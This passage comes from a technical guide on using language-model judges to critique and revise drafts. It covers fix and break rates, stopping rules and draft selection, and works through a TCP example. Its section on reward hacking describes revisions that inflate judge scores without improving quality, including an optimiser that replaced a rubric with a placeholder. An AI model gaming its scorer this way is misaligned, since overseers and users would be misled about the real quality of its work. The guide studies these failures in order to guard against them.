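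They then gave different revisers the same drafts to check whether poor drafts explained the poor results. On drafts by Llama 3.1 8B, Llama succeeded in 76% of cases and the larger Qwen3 14B in 17%. On Qwen's drafts, Llama succeeded in 85% and Qwen in 16%. Size is therefore a poor guide to how well a model revises, at least among small models. One Qwen model with 30 billion parameters typically left the word count unchanged when the feedback asked it to cut up to ten words or add up to twenty.

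Hitting an exact word count is an odd skill, so I wouldn't take a model's failure at it as strong evidence that the model can't correct a factual error, such as replacing "32,767" with "65,535".

A model that can't count its own words may still be able to copy a number from a critique. There is some evidence of a more relevant problem. In *Feedback Friction*, a 2025 paper that Jiang and colleagues cite, models sometimes kept their wrong answers even after receiving critiques written with access to the right ones.

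Carrying out an instruction is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the strongest current models. Builders who use a small model as the reviser to save money should test it on complaints known to be correct before they blame the judge.

### Who scores the revision

The largest gains come from a study in which a language model scored the results. Zhang and colleagues tested one round of revision on 200 medical and 200 scientific questions, each with its own rubric. The procedure had these steps:

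1. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the question.
2. A judge read the answer and the rubric and picked one to three general hints from a list of eight, such as "check factual claims" or "address every part of the request".
3. In a separate call, the judge wrote specific feedback from those hints, without seeing the rubric.
4. The first model revised its answer once.
5. GPT-OSS-120B scored the revision on each item of the rubric.

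Scores rose in all eight combinations of model, judge and subject, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. That consistency is impressive, and the separate call was a sensible way to stop the judge from copying the rubric into its feedback. But the hints still came from the grader's rubric, so the feedback pointed towards what the grader would reward. A plain instruction to revise produced most of the gain on IFEval by itself, and there was no comparison with one here.

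The starting scores were also low, from about 26 to 55 out of 100. An answer that meets only a third of its criteria can gain much more from revision than it can lose, as the break-even table would predict. A rubric score can also rise because the revised answer covers more points, even if it adds a false statement that no criterion mentions. The study is good evidence that feedback can make a weak answer more complete, but it did not measure whether individual claims became more accurate.

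Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion using a stricter standard. They had judges of 7 to 70 billion parameters criticise answers to mathematics, programming and instruction-following tasks, with up to nine revisions. To count as useful, the revised answers had to beat both the model's ordinary answer and the answer the same judge picked as the best of ten separate attempts. On average, no judge met this standard. The revised answers scored between 0.94 and 1.00 times as high as the better of those two alternatives.

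This means that the computing time used for revision would have been better spent elsewhere, not that every revision made an answer worse. On a given dataset, revision often beat one of the alternatives and lost to the other.

Zhou and colleagues also read more than 100 of the revisions. Some critiques praised a wrong answer because it was easy to follow, so the error remained. Others found minor style faults in a correct answer, and the model then changed the answer itself. Both failures could also happen with a technical draft, which is another reason to keep style out of a factual critique. The judges in this study are old and mostly small, so these failures are probably less common now.

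These differences explain much of the disagreement between the studies. Revision worked well when programs supplied the complaints, when a judge with the right material made few false complaints, or when the first answer was poor. It worked badly when a small model had to find its own mistakes in work that was mostly right. The size of the gain also depends on the scorer, and results from a program or an answer key deserve more weight than a rubric score from a related model.

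### Facts in longer prose

Very little of this evidence concerns factual claims in long technical documents. IFEval and the word-count tasks test the form of a response, GSM8K tests arithmetic, and the HaluEval answers are short. The financial answers contain facts and figures, but they are only about 50 words long.

The closest measurement is a small human study in *FactCorrector* (2026). The paper describes a method that revises long answers using feedback on incorrect passages and evidence that contradicts them. People checked 30 corrected answers claim by claim. The original answers averaged 2.3 wrong claims and 4.4 right ones.

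| Outcome | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong claims successfully corrected | 67.4% |
| Wrong claims not corrected far enough | 26.4% |
| Right claims preserved | 60.9% |
| Right claims not preserved | 27.7% |

The remaining claims were only partly preserved, overcorrected or invalid. The method corrected two thirds of the errors, which is a good result, but it also lost more than a quarter of the correct claims. In a typical answer, it corrected about 1.6 errors and lost about 1.2 correct claims.

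A claim counted as "not preserved" may have been dropped or replaced with something else rather than made false, so 27.7% is an upper estimate of $b$ and perhaps a fair estimate of lost content. These answers also had errors in one of every three claims. If the same rates applied to a draft of 100 claims with 5 errors, the revision would fix 3 errors and lose 26 of the 95 correct claims. A more careful method might lose far fewer from a cleaner draft, but we would have to count the lost claims to know.

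### Revising the TCP draft

All three complaints in the ReAct judge's critique of the TCP draft are correct and come with evidence, so the draft should clearly be revised. It hardly needs a reviser, because a program could make the three replacements and leave everything else untouched.

Replacing words mechanically can leave a contradiction behind. If a later sentence says that a sender must therefore stop after 32,767 bytes, correcting the first figure alone makes the text inconsistent. A language model is better at finding such sentences, but it needs firm limits. The revision prompt in *XQDT* (2026), a paper on measuring how well a text matches the structured data it describes, tells the model to treat feedback as a sign of possible trouble, check it against the source, make the smallest change that fixes the fault and return a correct text unchanged. For technical prose, similar instructions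 might read:

> Here is a draft, a list of complaints and the source passage for each complaint. Compare each complaint with its passage before changing anything. If the complaint is right, replace only the wrong words, then correct any other sentence that depends on them. If it is wrong, or the passage does not settle it, keep the original words and report the disagreement. If the passage supports a correction, correct the false claim instead of deleting it. Copy all other text exactly.

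A program can then compare the original with the revision and reject any change to a sentence that no complaint mentioned, unless the reviser has explained why the change depends on a correction. This check addresses the kind of damage that accounted for 146 of the 331 broken requirements on IFEval.

A complaint should reach the reviser only if it cites evidence the reviser can check, as in "The checksum is mandatory; see RFC 9293, section 3.1." If the judge says only that "the explanation of the checksum seems doubtful," it should either find a supporting passage or withdraw the complaint. A verdict of "cannot tell" should go to a person or prompt another search, because a reviser that receives it may well delete a true claim to be safe. If no complaint in the critique has evidence behind it, it is usually best to leave the draft alone.

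A builder can measure $f$ and $b$ by running the whole loop on the planted-error test and checking the revised text as well as the critique. The test needs many true claims. Suppose real drafts are 95% right and the loop fixes half of the errors. It then improves them only if $b$ is below

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.5}{0.95} \approx 2.6\%$$

If a reviser breaks none of $n$ true claims, the 95% upper limit on the rate at which it breaks them is roughly $3/n$. A reviser that breaks none of 50 true claims could therefore still have a rate of 6%, which would make these drafts worse. Showing that this loop does more good than harm takes about 115 true claims with none broken.

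## Limit the number of rounds and choose which draft to keep

A second or third revision can fix errors that the first one missed, but it can also introduce errors into claims that were correct. Each new draft responds to the judge's latest critique, so over several rounds the judge's scores can rise without the text becoming more accurate. Most of the benefit comes in the early rounds, and the last draft isn't always the best.

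### How small effects build up

If the fix rate $f$ and the break rate $b$ stay the same in every round, and $p_t$ is the share of right claims after round $t$, then

$$p_{t+1} = (1 - b)\,p_t + f\,(1 - p_t)$$

Over many rounds, $p_t$ moves towards a level that doesn't depend on the first draft:

$$p^* = \frac{f}{f + b}$$

With $f = 0.5$ and $b = 0.02$, that level is about 0.96. The loop improves a draft that is 90% correct, but lowers one that is 99% correct to about 96.5% in three rounds. In practice, the rates change as the loop runs, partly because a reviser fixes the easy errors first.

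Small biases build up too. A judge that wrongly flags a random 5% of true claims each round will flag about 19% of them at least once in four rounds. If the judge's preference for detail makes each revision 10% longer, five revisions make the text 61% longer.

### Three rounds with and without the task

Kumar and colleagues ran their revision loop for three rounds on 300 IFEval responses, with new judgments in each round. The table shows the share of requirements that the responses met.

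| Feedback | Before | After round 1 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that saw only the response | 0.851 | 0.731 | 0.683 |
| Judge that also saw the task | 0.851 | 0.899 | 0.926 |
| Only an instruction to revise | 0.851 | 0.910 | 0.899 |

Most of the harm from the uninformed judge came in the first round, when the pass rate fell by 12 points. It then fell to 0.706 and 0.683 in the next two rounds. The informed judge's gains shrank from 4.8 points in the first round to 2.5 in the second and 0.2 in the third.

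After one round, the plain instruction to revise did at least as well as the informed judge's feedback. Its score then fell by about a point, while the judge's feedback helped for one more round. The plain instruction's final score of 0.899 is close to the 0.90 the formula gives for the fix and break rates measured on the full set of responses, though some of that agreement may be chance.

Neither asking the informed judge fewer times nor making it stricter beat the plain instruction. Asking it once per round instead of three times gave a pass rate of 0.874, and acting only on faults that two versions of the judge both reported gave 0.893. With a perfect list of failed requirements, the loop reached 0.931, so the ordinary informed judge was near the limit of what this reviser could do.

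This was a single run with a small sample, so differences of a point or two mean little. Like the one-round results, it is only indirect evidence about factual accuracy.

### How a draft learns to please its judge

Reward hacking happens when a system raises its score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes instead of doing the task better. This can happen without intent, because a loop that keeps whatever scores well will tend to keep text that benefits from the judge's mistakes.

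The best demonstration with human raters is *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-3.5 edited 23 college application essays over five rounds. The same model, with a different prompt, scored each version out of ten and suggested changes. Three people with a background in the humanities rated each version against the same rubric, and nobody rated two versions from the same series of edits.

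The judge and the people gave the original essays similar scores. The judge then rated the edited essays much higher than the people did, and in the last round the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. People agreed that grammar and punctuation kept improving. Their scores for depth, detail and style levelled off after one round or got worse.

Another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier conversation, and its scores stayed close to the human ratings. This suggests that the problem came more from the shared history than from a general inability to judge essays. When the author and the judge could see different numbers of past rounds, the gap between the judge's scores and the human ratings was no longer statistically significant. A builder can easily do something similar by starting a new conversation for every critique and giving the judge only the current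 draft and its sources.

GPT-4 also gave inflated scores, but human ratings of its essays rose in the later rounds. There doesn't seem to be a later replication with human raters, which is a pity because both models are very old and essay quality is partly a matter of taste.

Newer experiments have found similar gaps with other methods. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B on school mathematics, using the model's own verdicts as the reward. In three of five runs, the judge came to accept between 81% and 86% of answers, up from about 65%, while the share that was correct stayed near 24%. In two of three runs, a Qwen judge also accepted over 60% of the wrong answers, up from 35%.

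A verifier that solved each problem without seeing the answer accepted only about 0.5% of wrong answers throughout. Training on its verdicts didn't make the model more accurate either, but the score didn't rise. For technical text, the equivalent is to ask the judge for the largest unscaled window before showing it the draft's figure.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example closer to a critique loop, in which a model repeatedly rewrote another system's prompt. One rewrite raised the judge's pass rate for that system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored favourably, but the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

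In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, Wahi (2026) describes an optimiser that was supposed to improve a code judge's instructions but replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the test program filled in a 3 for everything. Because human ratings averaged close to 3, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the placeholder was selected over the real rubric. Wahi's examples are one engineer's anecdotes from small test sets, but the mechanism is plausible.

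In a technical draft, the judge might stop objecting to sentences followed by an RFC number, and the reviser might then add RFC numbers everywhere. A program should check that each cited passage exists and contains the words attributed to it.

### Earlier mistakes in the conversation

Self-Refine gives the model all its earlier drafts and critiques so that it won't repeat its mistakes, but seeing this history can lead it to repeat them. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. The models typically performed 10–20% worse than when they started from scratch.

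The table shows the results for 13 hard problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition:

| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The stronger models lost much less, and they lost nothing on some other problem sets. In an arithmetic puzzle, the new solutions were also closer in structure to the wrong draft, so the models were reusing parts of its reasoning.

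Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't solve the problem of drag on most tests. The exception was MMLU, which depends more on knowledge than on reasoning, so drag may be a smaller problem for a single fact, such as the size of a header field, than for a long derivation.

Cheng's team also had GPT-OSS-20B revise its own answers repeatedly, whether they were right or wrong. Its accuracy declined over the rounds, while a majority vote among independent answers improved steadily. Majority voting doesn't work on whole pages of prose, but a builder can put one disputed question to the model in several new conversations and take the most common answer. If the model has firmly learned a false fact, most of the replies will repeat it, so a lookup is better wherever one is possible.

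A reviser can also stray from the original request. In *Another Turn, Better Output?*, Javaji, Gauri and Zhu (2025) ran 12-turn conversations with four models. From the second turn on, each model received only its previous output and a short instruction. The instruction was either vague, such as "improve it", or specific, such as a request to explain each step in more detail.

On coding problems, the better models did best on the first turn. Claude Sonnet 4 passed up to 90% of the problems on that turn, but pass rates often fell to near zero by the fourth. Much of this drop is probably due to the experiment's design, since a model that can't see the task can't check its code against it. A reviser that gets a draft and the instruction "make this clearer", but not the original request, has a similar problem.

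In mathematics, by contrast, Llama 3.1 8B was right about 82% of the time by the last turn when it had to elaborate on each step, compared with 34% for "improve it" and 44% for "make it better". This result needs confirmation, because it would be remarkable for such a small model on problems this difficult, and a language model marked the answers. The same model also padded its text when repeatedly asked for a more novel idea. Its final answer was over 16 times as long as its first, and fewer than 9% of the phrases were new.

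### Which draft to keep

The simplest loops return the last draft, which makes sense only if every round improves the text. In the IFEval run with the plain instruction, stopping after the first revision would have given a better result.

Another option is to keep whichever version the judge picks at each step. In *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao et al., 2025), one model revises an answer and then compares the new version with the old one. If it picks the new version, it revises that one next. If it picks the old version or rates the two about equal, the loop ends and returns the old version. The loop was limited to ten rounds and ran for 3.4 on average.

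GPT-4 preferred the result to the best of ten separate answers in 98.4% of comparisons. Its preference for polished answers probably explains much of that margin. The improvement was real but much smaller on a task with checkable results, finding acronyms for titles, where accuracy was 81.2%, compared with 74.8% for a single attempt.

The method compares each draft only with the one before it. Three revisions could each drop a minor qualifier without the judge detecting it, and no comparison would include all three losses. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, so a draft that has won every round may still lose to the original. Comparing the final draft with the original takes one more check and addresses both problems.

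Best-of-N avoids the chain because the model writes $N$ separate drafts and the judge picks one. Zhang and colleagues tested this on medical and scientific questions. The average gain over a single answer was 7.8 points out of 100 with four answers and 17.2 points with 40. The average quality of the answers hardly changed as $N$ rose, so the gain came from the judge's choices.

As in their test of revision, these gains are in rubric scores and may not reflect factual accuracy.

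Drawing more drafts also gives the judge more chances to make an unusual mistake. If a share $q$ of drafts has a fault that the judge mistakes for a strength, the chance that at least one of $N$ drafts has it is

$$1 - (1 - q)^N$$

Suppose each draft independently has a $q = 3\%$ chance of containing a worrying fault, such as a false number stated confidently with an invented citation. The chance that at least one draft has such a fault is 11% with four drafts and 70% with 40, though a faulty draft won't always be the one selected.

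A judge whose scores are accurate overall can still be bad at choosing between drafts. Suppose it gives every draft about TCP a 9 and every draft about an obscure protocol a 5. If the TCP drafts are more accurate on average, the scores will correlate well with accuracy, but they won't help choose between two TCP drafts. Conversely, Wahi points out that a judge that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly.

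In the closest measured example, Zhang and colleagues had judges pick the most promising of several partial answers, which the model then continued. Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 on scientific questions when it wrote an answer without a judge. It scored 40.5 when GPT-OSS-20B chose between four continuations at each step, and 51.0 with 20 continuations. When the same judge chose between complete answers, it improved the result in every setting. Choosing between partial answers did help in most other comparisons, but a builder should be wary of letting a judge select a technical draft paragraph by paragraph as the model writes it.

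For factual work, a sensible compromise is to write three or four complete drafts, keep the one with the fewest errors confirmed against the sources, and then correct those errors. The count should include missing required facts, because otherwise this method favors drafts that say little.

### Text labelled as revised

A judge may change its standards when it is told that a text is an improved version, which Lai and colleagues call "refinement-aware bias." This could affect comparisons between a revision and its original.

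Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, measured it with 500 questions. Six judges scored refined answers with and without the history of the refinement:

| Judge | Refined answer alone | With its history | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 7.51 | 7.68 | +0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.31 | 8.45 | +0.14 |
| Qwen2 | 7.29 | 7.39 | +0.10 |
| GLM-4 | 7.64 | 7.73 | +0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 7.44 | 7.20 | −0.24 |
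| ChatGPT | 5.23 | 4.94 | −0.29 |

The effects are small, and two judges became stricter. The history included both the original answer and a statement that someone had revised it, so a judge might have scored the new answer higher because the old one was worse. The table is therefore weak evidence about the effect of the label itself.

The judges never mentioned the refinement as a reason for their scores, so reading their explanations wouldn't reveal the bias. The builder can easily hide the label by calling the texts "Text A" and "Text B" in the comparison prompt, and should also remove version numbers and phrases such as "as corrected".

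### When to stop

Most loops stop after a fixed number of rounds. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) criticises this because the limit doesn't depend on what the model has written. Easy texts get more rounds than they need, and hard ones may get too few.

One alternative is to stop when the text stops changing. *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?* (2026) found that the changes between successive drafts shrink quickly, so most of the revision happens in the first few rounds. Stopping then saves money, but a draft can repeat the same error, such as a wrong figure of 32,767 bytes, in every round. *Semantic Early-Stopping* therefore also requires that a quality score, based on how well the text fits the retrieved sources, has stopped rising.

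Other rules weigh the improvement from another round against the resources it uses. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) found that, in the three models it measured, each round improved quality less than the one before but used about the same resources. Applying the same threshold in every round gave better results than running a fixed number of rounds. *Self-Review Framework for Enhancing Instruction Following Capability of LLM* (2025) found that quality levelled off after about three rounds and set its limit there.

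*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (2026) treats when to stop and which earlier version to return as one problem, and uses repeated before-and-after tests to decide when to stop. This approach is right for technical drafts too, because an extra round does no harm if the loop can still return the better version.

For factual checking, the natural signal to stop is that no supported complaint remains, but this is only as reliable as the judge's recall. A judge that misses a quarter of errors at random would miss a given error in two separate rounds about 6% of the time. Real judges tend to miss the same errors again, so an empty second critique is less reassuring than the 6% figure would imply. A limit of two rounds fits the IFEval results, and a text that still has supported complaints after that should go to a person.

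### A procedure

The steps below combine these findings. The evidence for them is uneven, and the studies discussed here didn't test the whole sequence.

| Step | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|
| 1. Change a claim only if a complaint cites a passage that contradicts it. | Partly measured: requiring citations reduced false alarms. The benefit to the revised text is inferred. |
| 2. Recheck every claim that was right before the revision. | Inferred from the requirements that models broke by accident on IFEval. |
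| 3. Compare the revision with the original in both orders, without labels or history. | Partly measured: without the history, GPT-3.5's essay scores stayed close to human ones. The benefit for facts is inferred. |
| 4. Keep the original on a tie. | Inferred. *Refine-n-Judge* has this rule but didn't test it separately. |
| 5. Stop when no supported complaint remains, or after two rounds. | The shrinking gains are measured on IFEval. The rule for facts is inferred. |
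| 6. Have an expert check a sample of the results. | Inferred. Kumar and colleagues recommend a check outside the loop. |

The comparison in step 3 should count supported errors and lost claims, because asking generally which text is better would let style influence the choice again.

Step 4 is debatable. Wahi keeps a change to a prompt if the measured pass rate stays the same or rises, which is reasonable when a fixed set of tests covers most of what matters. The checks on a technical draft are less complete, so an edit with no visible benefit isn't worth the risk that it may have done damage the checks missed.

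### The TCP draft from start to finish

The following run is invented, but its mistakes are plausible ones. Two of the draft's five claims are true at the start.

In the first round, the judge makes four complaints. Three are right and match the ReAct judge's critique of claims 1, 3 and 5. In the fourth, the judge disputes the claim that data reach the application in order, citing a passage about segments reaching the receiving machine out of order. The passage doesn't contradict the claim, so the complaint fails step 1 and the sentence stays.

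The reviser makes the three corrections but also introduces an error by changing the description of the header in the second claim from "at least 20 bytes long" to "20 bytes long". In step 2, the judge checks the new sentence against the definition of the Data Offset field and finds that headers can be longer, so a program restores the old wording.

The blind comparison finds three supported errors in the original and none in the revision, and no claim was lost, so the loop keeps the revision. Step 3 alone wouldn't have caught the broken header claim, because even with that error the revision had four true claims to the original's two and would have won.

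In the second round, a judge with no memory of the first objects that 65,535 should be 65,536. It cites the faulty figure in the introduction to the RFC on window scaling. The definition of the field supports 65,535, so the complaint fails. No supported complaint remains, and the loop stops with this text:

> RFC 9293 specifies TCP. The TCP header is at least 20 bytes long, and the unscaled window is at most 65,535 bytes. TCP delivers data to the application in order. The checksum is mandatory over IPv4.

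The table compares this run with a loop that acts on every complaint and never rechecks. The comparison assumes that the second judge misses the errors introduced in the first round.

| | Fixes and breaks, with the checks | True claims | Fixes and breaks, without the checks | True claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 2 of 5 | – | 2 of 5 |
| Round 1 | 3 fixes, 0 breaks | 5 of 5 | 3 fixes, 2 breaks | 3 of 5 |
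| Round 2 | 0 fixes, 0 breaks | 5 of 5 | 0 fixes, 1 break | 2 of 5 |

The careless loop ends with as many true claims as it started with, even though the reviser acted on every complaint, so a log of resolved complaints would make the loop look successful.

Expert review matters most for drafts that end with an empty critique, since the loop will release those without further checks. The expert should sample these drafts at random and check their claims without seeing the judge's verdicts. If 2 of 100 sampled claims are false, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, so one small sample can't show that the loop is reliable. Each error the expert finds should go into the planted-error test, along with the passage that disproves it.
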